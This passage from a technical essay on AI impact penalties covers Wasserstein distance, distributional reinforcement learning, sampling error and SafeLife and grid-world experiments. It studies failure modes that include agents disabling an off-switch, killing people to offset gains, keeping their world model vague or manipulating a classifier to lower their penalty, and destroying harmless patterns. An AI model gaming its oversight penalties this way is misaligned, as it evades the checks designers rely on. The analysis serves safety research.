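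A higher order also limits how far CVaR can fall. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that a budget of r at order p lets CVaR at level α worsen by at most r · α^(−1/p). At the 5% level, a budget of 1 allows a fall of 20 seedlings at order 1, 4.5 at order 2 and 2.1 at order 4. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) gives similar limits for a single quantile. The worst case uses the whole budget to move the runs beyond that quantile to the same value. In the greenhouse, this lowers the 5% quantile from 40 to 20 at order 1, but only to 35.5 at order 2.

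The order also determines how much a tiny probability matters. If 50 seedlings would certainly survive if nothing were done, an action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is at a distance from doing nothing of 0.00005 at order 1, 0.05 at order 2 and 1.6 at order 4.

### Choosing the distance between outcomes

All these results depend on d(x, y), the distance between outcomes. Zhu and colleagues stress that this distance is a modelling choice, since changing it can change the optimal transport plan between the same two distributions. For example, if every pair of different outcomes is one unit apart, Wasserstein distance becomes total variation, and losing one seedling counts as much as losing them all.

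*Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) applies the distance to an agent's choice of actions. It suggests equal distances between options that have no natural order, and longer distances across an important boundary. The greenhouse designer could use the second idea only if they knew that the customer needs forty seedlings. They could then add 50 to every distance that crosses from 40 or more to below 40. Moving a quarter of the probability from 40 to 39 would give a distance of 12.75 instead of 0.25.

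Under a badly chosen distance, the most important changes can count as small. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If distance measures how much mass has moved, killing every human is a trivial change by comparison. Similarly, according to an answer in the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a measure that ignores human values is likely to respond mostly to heat, air currents and the positions of molecules. An agent that can't perceive molecules would partly avoid this problem.

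The designer could instead count the steps needed to get from one state to another, as *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does to guide agents towards a goal. For an impact penalty, the designer should count the steps from the result of the action back to the baseline, because a robot can break a vase in one step but can't make it whole again in any number of steps. The designer should also set some high maximum for changes that the agent can't undo.

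The distance can also miss changes when the outcome is a single number, such as how many seedlings survive. Suppose 50 of the 100 seedlings are rare orchids. The robot's action kills all the orchids and saves the other 50 seedlings, whereas doing nothing would have saved the orchids and killed the others. In both cases 50 seedlings survive, so the distance is zero. If the outcome were a pair of numbers, the surviving orchids and the other survivors, the distance would be 50 + 50 = 100. A distance between such lists of outcomes can also detect goals that fail together. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) scores side effects with a distance of this kind.

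When several numbers describe each result, the designer can no longer use the area between two curves. Zhu and colleagues report that finding the exact transport plan for N samples from each distribution takes time proportional to N³ log N. The sliced Wasserstein distance is a faster substitute. It projects the samples onto many random directions, each a weighted sum of the outcomes, and averages the one-dimensional distances.

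Lazzati and Metelli propose a stricter version for an unknown reward, which takes the largest Wasserstein distance over all rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Some of these rewards give every possible sequence of states and actions a different total, so the measure is zero only if the distribution of the agent's behaviour and surroundings, as represented in the states, is unchanged.

Including more in the measured outcome can also hide a change. In the previous section, noise from the rest of the district made the loaded coin dominate doing nothing. Probability then moves only upward, so the Wasserstein distance equals the change in the mean. The distance falls from 45 for the greenhouse alone to 5 for the whole district, the same value AUP would give.

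Some variants of the distance are unsuitable for detecting disasters. Partial transport, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for data with outliers, leaves a fixed share of the probability unmatched. If that share is 2%, option B and the controller that never fails both have a distance of 4.8, because the optimal transport plan leaves out option B's two extremes.

### Paying for gains

Wasserstein distance penalizes movement in either direction. Option D, which saves thirty extra seedlings in any weather, therefore gets a penalty more than five times as large as option B's. Like AUP, this measure discourages harmless improvements as well as gathering power.

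The distance can even stay the same when an action adds a risk of disaster. Suppose that taking down the shade cloth saves thirty extra seedlings but also creates a 10% chance that all the seedlings die. The downward movement is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The upward movement falls from 30 to 26, because the runs that end in disaster no longer contribute a gain. The distance is therefore still 30, and the risk adds nothing to the robot's penalty. If removing the cloth saved forty extra seedlings, the same risk would lower the distance from 40 to 39. Higher orders help only a little. With thirty extra seedlings, the risk raises the distance from 30 to 30.3 at order 2 and to 31 at order 4.

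Penalizing gains less than losses fixes this. If upward movement counts half as much, option D has a penalty of 15, and adding the 10% risk raises it to 17. If upward movement doesn't count at all, the penalty equals the first-order violation. Adding the risk then raises the penalty from 0 to 4, but the penalty no longer discourages the agent from gathering power.

Any penalty on gains can also lead an AI to offset them. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Counting gains at half weight would weaken the incentive to kill but wouldn't remove it.

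Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty. If the AI's task is to send a message, the designer compares worlds with the AI on and off in which the same message goes out. This comparison requires a second system that could produce the message by chance. The AI then receives no penalty for the message, however dangerous its contents, but is still penalized for anything else it changes.

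For physical tasks, the designer has to decide how far the exemption extends. Arbital gives the example of an AI that paints cars pink. People will notice the new color, and the penalty shouldn't discourage that. But if the exemption covers every consequence of the paint, it also covers paint made of nanomachines that keep copying themselves.

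## Estimating the two distributions

The greenhouse example gives every probability exactly. A real agent has to estimate two outcome distributions for each auxiliary goal, one for its action and one for doing nothing. It can simulate both options many times and count the outcomes, or it can learn to predict the distributions from single steps of experience, an approach called distributional reinforcement learning.

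### Learning a distribution instead of an average

A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of what follows. Bellemare and colleagues drop the averaging:

Z(s, a) ≝ R(s, a) + γ · Z(S′, A′)

Here Z is the random return, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and ≝ means that both sides have the same distribution. To update its prediction, the agent takes the distribution it predicts for the next state, scales it by γ and shifts it by the reward. If several next states are possible, it mixes their distributions.

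For a fixed policy, these updates converge to the true distribution. Each round multiplies the largest Wasserstein error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.996 the error halves at least every 173 rounds. The error may not shrink when measured in total variation, because multiplying outcomes by γ brings them closer together without changing how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

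A computer can store only an approximation of each distribution. The C51 method (Bellemare et al., 2017) fixes 51 possible returns and learns the probability of each. When an updated outcome falls between two of these values, C51 splits the outcome's probability between them. With values at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 seedlings, for example, an outcome of 40 becomes 25 with probability 40% and 50 with probability 60%. This keeps the average the same but raises the variance for doing nothing from 50 to 125. C51 also moves any outcome beyond the range to the nearest end, so it can record a disaster as a moderate loss if the range doesn't extend low enough.

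QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, does the reverse. It fixes the probability of each of N values at 1/N and learns the values. To find the 5% quantile, the agent raises its estimate by 0.05 of a step whenever a sampled outcome is higher and lowers it by 0.95 of a step whenever the outcome is lower. The estimate settles where 5% of outcomes fall below it. The lowest value settles at the 1/(2N) quantile, so with fewer than 50 values, all of them settle at 50 seedlings for option B, and the agent predicts that the controller never fails. With 100 values, it can represent option B exactly.

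Minimizing the Wasserstein distance to the sampled outcomes directly generally gives the wrong answer, according to the same paper. Suppose a controller kills every seedling 1% of the time and otherwise saves 50, and the agent predicts that the controller fails with probability q. The distance from the prediction to a single sampled run is 50(1 − q) if the controller failed and 50q if it didn't. The average is 50(0.01 + 0.98q), which is lowest at q = 0. An agent trained this way on one run at a time would learn that the controller never fails, a bias that quantile regression avoids.

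### How accurate the predictions are

Distributional methods first became popular because they improved scores in video games, which is weak evidence that their distributions are accurate. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the methods help even when the distributions are inaccurate, and that quantile methods can settle on any of several answers, none of which has to be the true distribution. The distributional method C51 often predicted a bell-shaped spread of returns in deterministic Atari games.

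*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares predictions with actual returns for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For each of three methods, an interval that should have contained 80% of the returns contained 5% or less. Most of the error was in the mean. With the mean corrected, the intervals contained 92% to 97%, so they were also too wide. An impact penalty compares two predictions, so an error in the mean cancels if it is the same for both. Otherwise, the penalty measures the error as well as the impact.

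Some newer methods use flow matching, which turns random noise into a plausible return in many small steps. *Value Forcing* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier versions of these methods often collapsed towards a single value. This would defeat the purpose of a distributional penalty. If both distributions collapse to their means, the Wasserstein distance between them is just the difference between the means, and option A again receives no penalty.

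Zheng and colleagues apply a version of the distributional equation at every noise level τ, from pure noise at τ = 0 to the finished return at τ = 1:

Z(s, a, τ) ≝ τ · R(s, a) + γ · Z(S′, A′, τ) + (1 − τ) · √(1 − γ²) · N

N is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. At τ = 0, multiplying standard normal noise by γ lowers its variance from 1 to γ², and the last term brings it back to 1. An earlier method left this term out, which makes the equation wrong at every noise level except τ = 1. The new method avoided the collapse and outperformed earlier ones across 26 tasks with fixed datasets, especially when data was limited. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such methods as largely untested when the agent keeps learning from new experience and the return distribution shifts.

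In their 2026 survey, Zhu and colleagues also describe SinkhornDRL, which can learn the joint distribution of several rewards. An impact penalty would need that joint distribution to detect goals that fail together. Zhu and colleagues caution that SinkhornDRL's convergence results depend on particular assumptions.

A designer should also check what a method was built to do. *DVPO* (2025) uses predicted return distributions to train language models, but its training objective is designed to compress the lower tail. This compression may help with noisy training data, but in an impact penalty it could hide the outcomes that matter most.

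### When several policies are optimal

To compute a penalty on distributions, we have to specify which policy the agent would follow for an auxiliary goal, even if several are equally good, because policies with the same mean can have different distributions. AUP uses only the mean, so any of these policies gives the same penalty.

Suppose that after doing nothing, the robot can tend the seedlings in two ways. If it waters them by hand, 40, 50 or 60 survive, with the usual probabilities. If it uses an untested fertilizer, there is a 50% chance that all 100 survive and a 50% chance that none do. Both policies average 50 surviving seedlings, so both are optimal.

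If the baseline assumes hand watering, the Wasserstein distance for option A is 45. If it assumes the fertilizer, the baseline has the same distribution as option A, so the distance is zero. The choice can also penalize a harmless detour. If the agent's calculation assumes hand watering after inaction and the fertilizer after the detour, the detour has a penalty of 45.

Near ties cause the same problem as exact ties, which may be rare. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which an agent will choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays either 1 + ε or −1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, the gamble is slightly better. If the agent's estimates of both payoffs are too low by 0.02, the sure 0 looks better, so one step earlier the agent predicts 0 for certain, and the Wasserstein error grows from 0.02 to 1.

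This is why distributional methods are less stable when the agent is still looking for the best policy (control) than when it evaluates a fixed policy. In control, the means still converge, but the distributions may not. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which a gamble and a sure 0 have exactly the same expected value. Their rule picks the gamble whenever the agent currently predicts a sure 0, and the sure 0 otherwise, so the prediction alternates forever.

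Later proofs work around the problem in different ways. *ADDQ* (2025) assumes that only one policy is optimal. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that an agent can approach the best possible score on a suitable objective even if no optimal return distribution exists. That is enough when the goal is only a high score, but an impact penalty has to be calculated from the return distribution itself.

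### Breaking ties

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) puts all possible outcome distributions in a fixed order and breaks ties by choosing the earliest. This makes the choice definite, but the order is arbitrary, so the fertilizer could come before hand watering.

*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) instead treats tied actions equally. In the simplest version of its method, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where τ is now a temperature. As τ falls towards zero, the agent stops choosing inferior actions. But the Q-values also depend slightly on the temperature, and dividing them by a tiny τ can magnify these small differences enough to make the agent favour one tied action over another. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore calculate the Q-values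 at a much lower temperature, such as τ², than the one the agent uses to act. They prove that the policy then approaches an even choice among the best actions and, if the number of actions is finite, that its return distribution converges too. They don't yet know how low the temperature has to be for a given accuracy.

In the greenhouse, choosing evenly between the tied policies would mean watering by hand half the time and using the fertilizer half the time. The distance for option A would then be 22.5, half the distance under hand watering. A more cautious rule for an impact penalty is to choose the tied policy with the highest CVaR. That policy is hand watering, so using it for the baseline makes the distance for option A 45 again.

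Neither rule prevents sudden switches at near ties if the temperature is zero. With a temperature of one seedling, an estimated lead of 0.2 seedlings raises the probability of the favoured policy only from 50% to 55%, so small errors have small effects, but the resulting policy is slightly worse than optimal. The designer could also train the auxiliary policies and then freeze them, which restores the convergence guarantee for fixed policies. But a frozen policy may perform badly after a harmless change to its surroundings, and the penalty would then treat that change as harmful.

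### How many runs it takes

Even with a fixed policy, the agent may never see a rare outcome. If the designer simulates option B 100 times, the chance that the controller never fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 299 runs. For a disaster with probability p, the required number is roughly 3/p, so a one-in-ten-thousand disaster requires about 30,000 runs.

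Estimating how often a failure happens requires seeing it more than once. Estimating a 1% probability with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes 9,900 runs.

An optimizer makes the problem worse because it compares many plans. Suppose it considers 20 plans, each with a 1% chance of killing every seedling, and simulates each one 300 times. The chance that at least one plan shows no failures is about 63%, and the optimizer will tend to choose such a plan because it looks safest. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 594 runs per plan. The designer can instead simulate the chosen plan again with fresh random numbers, since the new runs had no influence on the choice.

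Learning from single steps can reduce the number of runs needed. If a disaster requires two independent faults, each with a probability of 10%, it happens in 1% of runs. But 29 observations of each step give a 95% chance of seeing that step's fault at least once. An agent that uses the distributional equation can combine the two faults and predict a disaster it has never seen. This doesn't help if the disaster comes from a single rare fault.

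### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Lazzati and Metelli show that the choice of distance can greatly affect how much data an agent needs. They construct an imitation-learning task with S states and H steps in which (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 recorded runs of the expert still leave an expected total variation error of at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. With 11 states and 10 steps, that is almost a billion runs. This holds even if the learner knows the reward and exactly how the environment works.

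Estimation is difficult when the reward gives every possible sequence of states and actions a different total. Total variation treats two totals as entirely different even if they are almost equal, so the learner has to estimate the probabilities of individual sequences accurately.

For Wasserstein distance, the learner can round the rewards and treat similar totals as the same. If it knows how the environment works, it needs a number of runs proportional to at most

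(H²/ε²) · ln(1/δ)

to get within ε of the expert's distribution with probability 1 − δ. The number of states and actions doesn't matter. For an estimate that is accurate for every reward function with values between 0 and 1 per step, the bound is larger, but still only proportional to S · A · H³/ε² apart from logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. This is encouraging for an impact penalty, which is meant to protect goals the designer hasn't thought of.

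In simulations with 300 states and five steps, the average Wasserstein error of the estimated distribution fell from 0.169 with 20 runs to 0.043 with 300 runs and 0.008 with 10,000 runs. Using 500 times as much data reduced the error by a factor of about 21, close to the square root of 500.

However, Wasserstein distance is easier to estimate partly because it gives little weight to rare events. In the greenhouse, an estimate can be within 0.4 seedlings of the truth and still leave out a 1% chance of losing everything.

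### The floor under a budget

Estimation error also limits how strict a penalty can be. Suppose the designer simulates doing nothing 100 times, then another 100 times with different random numbers, and compares the two batches. The true distance is zero, but the average estimate is about 1 seedling. With n runs in each batch, the average estimate is approximately 9.8/√n. Unlike the penalty for doing nothing under independent draws, this error shrinks as the number of runs grows, but lowering it to 0.1 seedlings takes about 9,500 runs per batch.

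With 100 runs, a budget of 1 would therefore reject doing nothing about four times in ten. The designer could raise the budget to 2, but then an action with a 5% chance of killing every seedling could pass. Any usable budget has to be larger than the estimation error, which leaves room for an optimizer to change the distribution of outcomes.

Higher orders of Wasserstein distance allow less risk for the same budget, but they magnify sampling error. With 100 runs per batch, the estimated distance for doing nothing averages more than 5 seedlings at order 4. Halving that estimate takes 256 times as many runs, because the error in the probabilities falls with the square root of the number of runs, and the order-4 distance scales with the fourth root of that error. High-order distances are usually easier to estimate when the baseline has no gaps between its outcomes.

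If the simulator allows it, the designer can use the same random numbers to sample both distributions, which removes the error when the agent does nothing. The designer can also measure the average distance between two batches of samples in which the agent does nothing and subtract it from every penalty, but real effects smaller than the remaining noise will still be hard to detect.

### Whose probabilities these are

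The agent generates both distributions in the penalty from its own world model, so more runs reduce sampling error but can't correct errors in the model. Bellemare and colleagues stress that the return distribution, in theory, describes only randomness in the environment, not uncertainty about how the environment works. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* points out that the spread quantile methods learn in practice mixes the two.

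A vague model makes every action look less harmful. Suppose the robot gives weight w to a distribution in which any number of seedlings might survive, whatever it does, and weight 1 − w to an accurate prediction. The gap between the cumulative curves for the action and for doing nothing is then 1 − w times its true size everywhere, so the Wasserstein distance shrinks by the same factor. With w = 0.9, the penalty for option A falls from 45 to 4.5. AUP has the same weakness, and its penalty for option D falls from 30 to 3. The designer could compensate by multiplying λ by ten, but would need to know w to choose that factor.

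An agent that can influence its own model therefore has a reason to keep it vague. It could avoid collecting certain data or ignore a sensor. Since a model that was vague about everything would also make the agent worse at its task, the agent would benefit most from one that is accurate about the crate and vague about the seedlings.

Naiff and Goel compare tampering with a world model to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. They think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even greater, because it helps the agent achieve goals in the real world, not just obtain a good signal. They also warn that, even without tampering, an agent's measure of impact may stop matching what people mean by impact as the agent learns more about the world. In 2023 they found little research on either problem in connection with low-impact AI, and considered both as important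 as choosing the baseline and the measure.

A model's predictions can also be precise but wrong. Zhu and colleagues describe how small errors in predicting one step can grow over many steps, and how a policy can learn to exploit the model's flaws. One remedy is to train the model to avoid the errors that would change decisions most. For an impact penalty, the designer should consider how errors affect the auxiliary goals as well as the task, because a model trained only to move crates may predict seedlings poorly.

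Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on human judgements of impact after the agent has learned its world model, with the training designed to leave that model unchanged. This approach is untested, and they acknowledge that the agent may learn to manipulate the classifier or exploit its mistakes. For future research, they also propose testing impact measures in toy worlds where the agent has an imperfect model that improves over time.

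If the agent is unsure which of several specific models is right, the designer can calculate the penalty within each one and then average the penalties. In option A, one model of the plumbing might predict that the valve brings full heat, and another that it cuts the heat off. The distance from doing nothing is 50 in each, so the average is 50, compared with 45 when the agent blends the two predictions first. Even AUP's difference of averages is 50 within each model, although it is zero for the blend. The averaged Wasserstein penalty can never be lower than the blended one, so an agent gains nothing by being unsure which model is right. But averaging doesn't help if every model's predictions about the seedlings are vague. And if the models are so detailed that each one fixes the week's weather, a harmless action that reshuffles the weather will again have a penalty.

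The designer can remove the agent's influence over the model by having a separate system estimate both distributions and training that system only to predict accurately. The penalty then gives the agent no direct reason to prefer a vague model, although the agent may still affect the data the system receives. The separate system also has to know at least as much as the agent about the effects that matter. Naiff and Goel note that an agent may know of long-term effects that its designers can't foresee, and a less capable predictor could miss them too.

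## Testing a penalty before trusting it

A designer can test a penalty on paper before training an agent or estimating any probabilities. The designer assumes that the agent can bring about any distribution of outcomes and knows every probability exactly, then looks for the distribution with the highest chance of disaster among those the penalty accepts. A real agent can bring about fewer distributions, so this chance is an upper limit on the risk that a correctly calculated penalty can miss.

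### The worst distribution a penalty accepts

In the greenhouse, the unknowns are the probabilities p₀, p₁, …, p₁₀₀ of each number of survivors. The designer makes p₀, the chance of losing every seedling, as large as possible. The probabilities can't be negative, they have to add up to 1, and they have to satisfy the penalty. For AUP with one goal, this means keeping the mean at 50:

Σ x · pₓ = 50

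This is a linear programme, because p₀ and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software can solve it almost instantly, but the greenhouse example is simple enough to solve by hand.

If only the mean is fixed, p₀ can be at most 50%. The function 1 − x/100 equals 1 at x = 0 and is never negative, so its average is at least p₀. That average is 1 − 50/100 = 1/2, and option A reaches this limit.

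If the variance also has to stay at 50, the function (x − 51)²/51² can be used in the same way. The average of (x − 51)² is the variance plus 1, or 51, so p₀ can be at most 51/51² = 1/51, about 2%. An action reaches this limit if it kills every seedling one time in 51 and otherwise saves 51. This limit is a case of the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, one of the classic moment problems that *Tight Bounds for a Class of Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Risk Measures* (2020) extends to uncertain distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives general methods for deriving such limits. Matching the third and fourth moments as well lowers the limit to 1 in 2,452, or 0.04%.

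Suppose instead that the penalty compares the mean and CVaR at 5%. After doing nothing, the worst 5% of runs contribute 0.05 × 40 = 2 seedlings to the mean, so the other 95% have to contribute 48, an average of about 50.5. If a share p of all runs ends with no survivors, the remaining 0.05 − p of the tail has to supply the 2 seedlings. No run in the tail can end with more than 50.5 survivors, because the tail contains the worst runs. This means 0.05 − p is at least 2/50.5, so p is at most 1/96, or 1.04%. If only whole seedlings count, the limit is exactly 1%, and option B is the worst distribution that the penalty accepts. (CVaR takes several linear programmes, one for each possible threshold b in its formula.)

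For Wasserstein distance, the unknowns are the amounts of probability that the transport plan moves. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) describes the largest distance allowed as a budget for transport. If that distance is 1, the plan can move a probability of at most 1/40, or 2.5%, from 40 seedlings to 0. If the mean also has to stay at 50, half the distance must come from moving other probability upward, so the limit falls to 1.25%.

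The strict dominance rule, which requires an action to dominate or equal the baseline, accepts no chance of disaster. The permissive rule, which rejects an action only if the baseline dominates it, can accept a chance of disaster of up to just under 50% under second-order dominance, and any chance short of certainty under first-order dominance.

### The measures side by side

These limits are not directly comparable, because the Wasserstein penalty has a budget and the others require an exact match. With a budget of zero, the Wasserstein penalty would allow only the baseline distribution. The table therefore gives two limits on the chance of losing every seedling, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of one seedling.

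The last four columns give the penalty for each option, in seedlings, before scaling. If a measure compares several numbers, the entry is the largest change in any of them. Moments are converted to their roots, so variance becomes standard deviation. The penalty includes both rises and falls in the mean, but only falls in CVaR.

| | Limit, no tolerance | Limit, one seedling | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
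| Mean alone (AUP) | 50% | 51% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Mean and variance | 2.0% | 2.6% | 42.9 | 0 | 15.3 | 30 |
| First four moments | 0.04% | 0.11% | 42.9 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 30 |
| Mean and CVaR at 5% | 1.04% | 1.2% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Mean and CVaR at 1% | 0.20% | 0.24% | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 2.5% | 45 | 5.6 | 13.3 | 30 |
| Energy distance | 0 | 11.2% | 42.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 45 |
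| Size of first-order violation | 0 | 2.5% | 22.5 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Largest fall in CVaR at any level | 0 | 0 | 45 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Permissive dominance, second order | just under 50% | – | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Strict dominance | 0 | – | reject | reject | reject | accept |

Wasserstein distance and the energy distance look perfect with no tolerance, but with a tolerance of one seedling, Wasserstein distance allows about as much risk as comparing the mean and variance does, and the energy distance allows more than four times as much. The four-moment comparison has a very low limit, but it depends on the fourth moment, which is hard to estimate.

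An agent that weighs a penalty against its task reward has a tolerance too, even if the designer never sets one. With the scale of 50 and λ = 0.67, a penalty of one seedling offsets 0.0134 of task reward. If the crate is worth 1 by the short cut and 0.95 by the safe route, the robot will accept a penalty of up to 3.7 seedlings to take the short cut. If the penalty is Wasserstein distance, the robot will therefore accept up to a 9.3% chance of losing everything. If the penalty is the largest fall in CVaR, it will accept no such chance, because even the smallest has a penalty of 40.

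A low limit isn't enough to recommend a measure, because a penalty that rules out every action has a limit of zero. The designer should also list harmless actions, such as taking a short detour or using a controller that never fails, and check that the penalty still allows them.

The search should also cover outcomes that matter jointly. If the penalty checks two greenhouses separately, a shared heater that doubles the chance of losing both passes every measure in the table, including strict dominance.

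### Grid worlds without chance

Most published experiments on impact penalties date from 2018 to 2021. They used small learning agents in simple simulations, so they are now mostly of historical interest, but they are still the main experimental evidence for AUP and relative reachability.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one possible side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck
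- bumping into a person who paces back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- stopping a pallet before it reaches a person

The agent earned 1 for completing its task and lost 2 on a hidden score for the side effect. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. In each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent then trained for 6,000 episodes. The researchers averaged the results over 50 trials.

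A version of AUP that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model achieved the best result in all five worlds. Changing one design choice at a time produced different failures. When AUP counted only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch. With a baseline of inaction from the start, it put the vase back. With the starting state as the baseline, it disabled the off-switch and stopped the pallet. Relative reachability failed in the off-switch and vase worlds, which Turner and colleagues attribute to its baseline and to counting only losses. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed only in the off-switch world.

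*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes these worlds as deterministic, so each action had only one possible outcome. A Wasserstein penalty with the same goals would therefore have given the same penalties as AUP. The experiments support AUP's baseline and its use of the absolute value, but they can't show whether comparing averages is safe.

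Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines and three ways of measuring change. Their measures of change were how hard it is to return to the baseline state, relative reachability and attainable utility. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight strengths and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer can't choose the strength this way outside a test, so the results show the best each penalty could do.

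The rescaled hidden score is 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour. An agent with no penalty already scored 0.98 in the world with the vase on the conveyor belt and 0.8 in the sushi restaurant. These two worlds therefore mostly test whether a penalty causes harm that an ordinary agent would avoid. A third world, where a box blocks the way, tests whether a penalty prevents harm. The agent with no penalty scored 0 there because it pushed the box into a corner. An agent whose penalty measured only how hard it was to return to the baseline state also scored 0. Agents with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both scored close to 1.

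These experiments couldn't test gambles either, since the reachability estimates assume a deterministic environment. Krakovna and colleagues left the stepwise baseline out of their off-switch experiment because their method for calculating inaction rollouts also assumes a deterministic environment, and that environment wasn't deterministic.

### SafeLife and its random patterns

Some levels of SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, have "spawners", cells that keep creating new yellow cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley built 100 fixed test levels of each type, each on a 26-by-26 grid. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns without disturbing green patterns, which have no effect on its reward.

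The first attempt was a simple measure that penalized the agent for each cell that differed from the start of the level. On levels with no random cells, the strongest penalty reduced damage to green patterns in the removal task from 0.27 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is no damage and 1 is roughly complete destruction. But the share of the task that the agent completed also fell, from 76% to 53%.

The same penalty made the agent much less safe on levels with spawners. In the removal task, a mild version raised damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. Sampling error alone accounts for about 0.1. Damage to the green patterns fell only from 0.28 to 0.23. The average episode grew from 131 steps to 988, close to the maximum of 1,000. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that each new yellow cell took the level further from its starting state, so the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying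 yellow cells. In an otherwise empty region, it would destroy the spawners to stop them from creating new patterns.

This failure came from the baseline, which included none of the changes that would have happened anyway, rather than from comparing averages. A penalty that compares distributions can produce the same behaviour. If the penalty is E|X − Y|, with X and Y drawn independently, an agent can also lower it by removing harmless randomness, so a test of any new penalty should include some randomness that the agent ought to leave alone.

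In another task, the agent only had to cross the level and reach the exit. A very weak penalty cut the share of levels the agent completed from 64% to 7% and did nothing to protect the green patterns.

### What SafeLife's score can detect

SafeLife scores side effects with an earth-mover (Wasserstein) distance between two maps of averages, not between two distributions of outcomes. After the agent finishes, the simulator runs the level for another 1,000 steps and records how much of that time each cell is green. It does the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. The distance measures how much green cells would have to be moved across the grid to turn one map into the other.

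Moving a cell by k squares counts as tanh(k/5), which is 0.20 for one square and close to 1 for a long move. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* that the simulator then divides the total by the average number of green cells in the untouched copy. In their example, an agent disturbs a level with seven green cells and four of them die, so the score is 4/7. The score can exceed 1 if the agent causes more green cells to grow.

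The simulator averages over time first, so the score misses some changes. A cell that is green on every other step has the same average as one that is green for 500 steps and then dead for 500. The score also treats each cell separately, so it doesn't show whether cells die together or at different times.

The score does detect gambles that are settled by the end of an episode. Suppose touching a pattern of four green cells kills it half the time and otherwise adds four more. The score is 4 in either case, because the simulator scores each run before the runs are averaged. An AUP penalty whose only auxiliary goal gives one point per green cell would be zero, because the average number of green cells stays the same.

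This way of scoring uses time as a substitute for probability. It assumes that watching one run for 1,000 steps reveals everything that could have happened. Wainwright and Eckersley consider this assumption reasonable in SafeLife, whose patterns soon settle down or keep changing at random. It would fail in the greenhouse, where the weather determines each week's result once. Two independent runs in which the robot did nothing could end with 40 and 60 survivors, and the score would count the difference as a side effect.

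### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They trained agents on sets of eight randomly generated levels and evaluated them on the same levels, generally with four sets per task and about five runs per set. They tuned the settings only on the easy version of the pattern-creation task. The table compares AUP, using one auxiliary goal, with the same learning method without a penalty.

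| Task | Random cells | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy | No | 28% | higher |
| Removing patterns, easy | No | about 75% | about the same |
| Creating patterns among more green cells | No | 63% | lower |
| Creating patterns near spawners | Yes | 39% | 111% |

On the level with spawners, the simple penalty on differences from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward. AUP's good result there shows that it can work when the surroundings change at random. The result is weak evidence about how AUP handles gambles, because no action in these levels was designed to trade a chance of losing green cells against an equal chance of gaining them. The results are also averages over episodes, so a side-effect score of 39% could mean that the agent did less damage in every episode, or that it usually did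 none and occasionally destroyed everything. A designer would need the scores of individual episodes to tell the difference.

Agents trained with AUP also tended to cause more side effects as the number of training levels increased, but they still caused fewer than agents trained without a penalty, even when every episode took place in a new level.

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) used a Wasserstein distance in a SafeLife penalty, but to compare policies rather than outcomes. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then penalized a second agent when its probabilities of choosing each action differed from the first agent's. The first agent's training carried over to new tasks, and the results were competitive with a direct penalty on side effects. But the distance between two policies doesn't depend on what their actions lead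 to. If the first agent would never turn a valve, the second gets the same penalty for turning it whether doing so is harmless or kills every seedling half the time.

Burden and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for 5, 10 and 30 million steps and evaluated each on 13,000 episodes of varying difficulty. They found that side effects sometimes varied irregularly with other measures of an agent's behaviour, and depended heavily on how capable the agent was relative to the size and complexity of its environment. A penalty that passes a test with one agent therefore needs testing again with a more capable one.

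### Tests from 2025 and 2026

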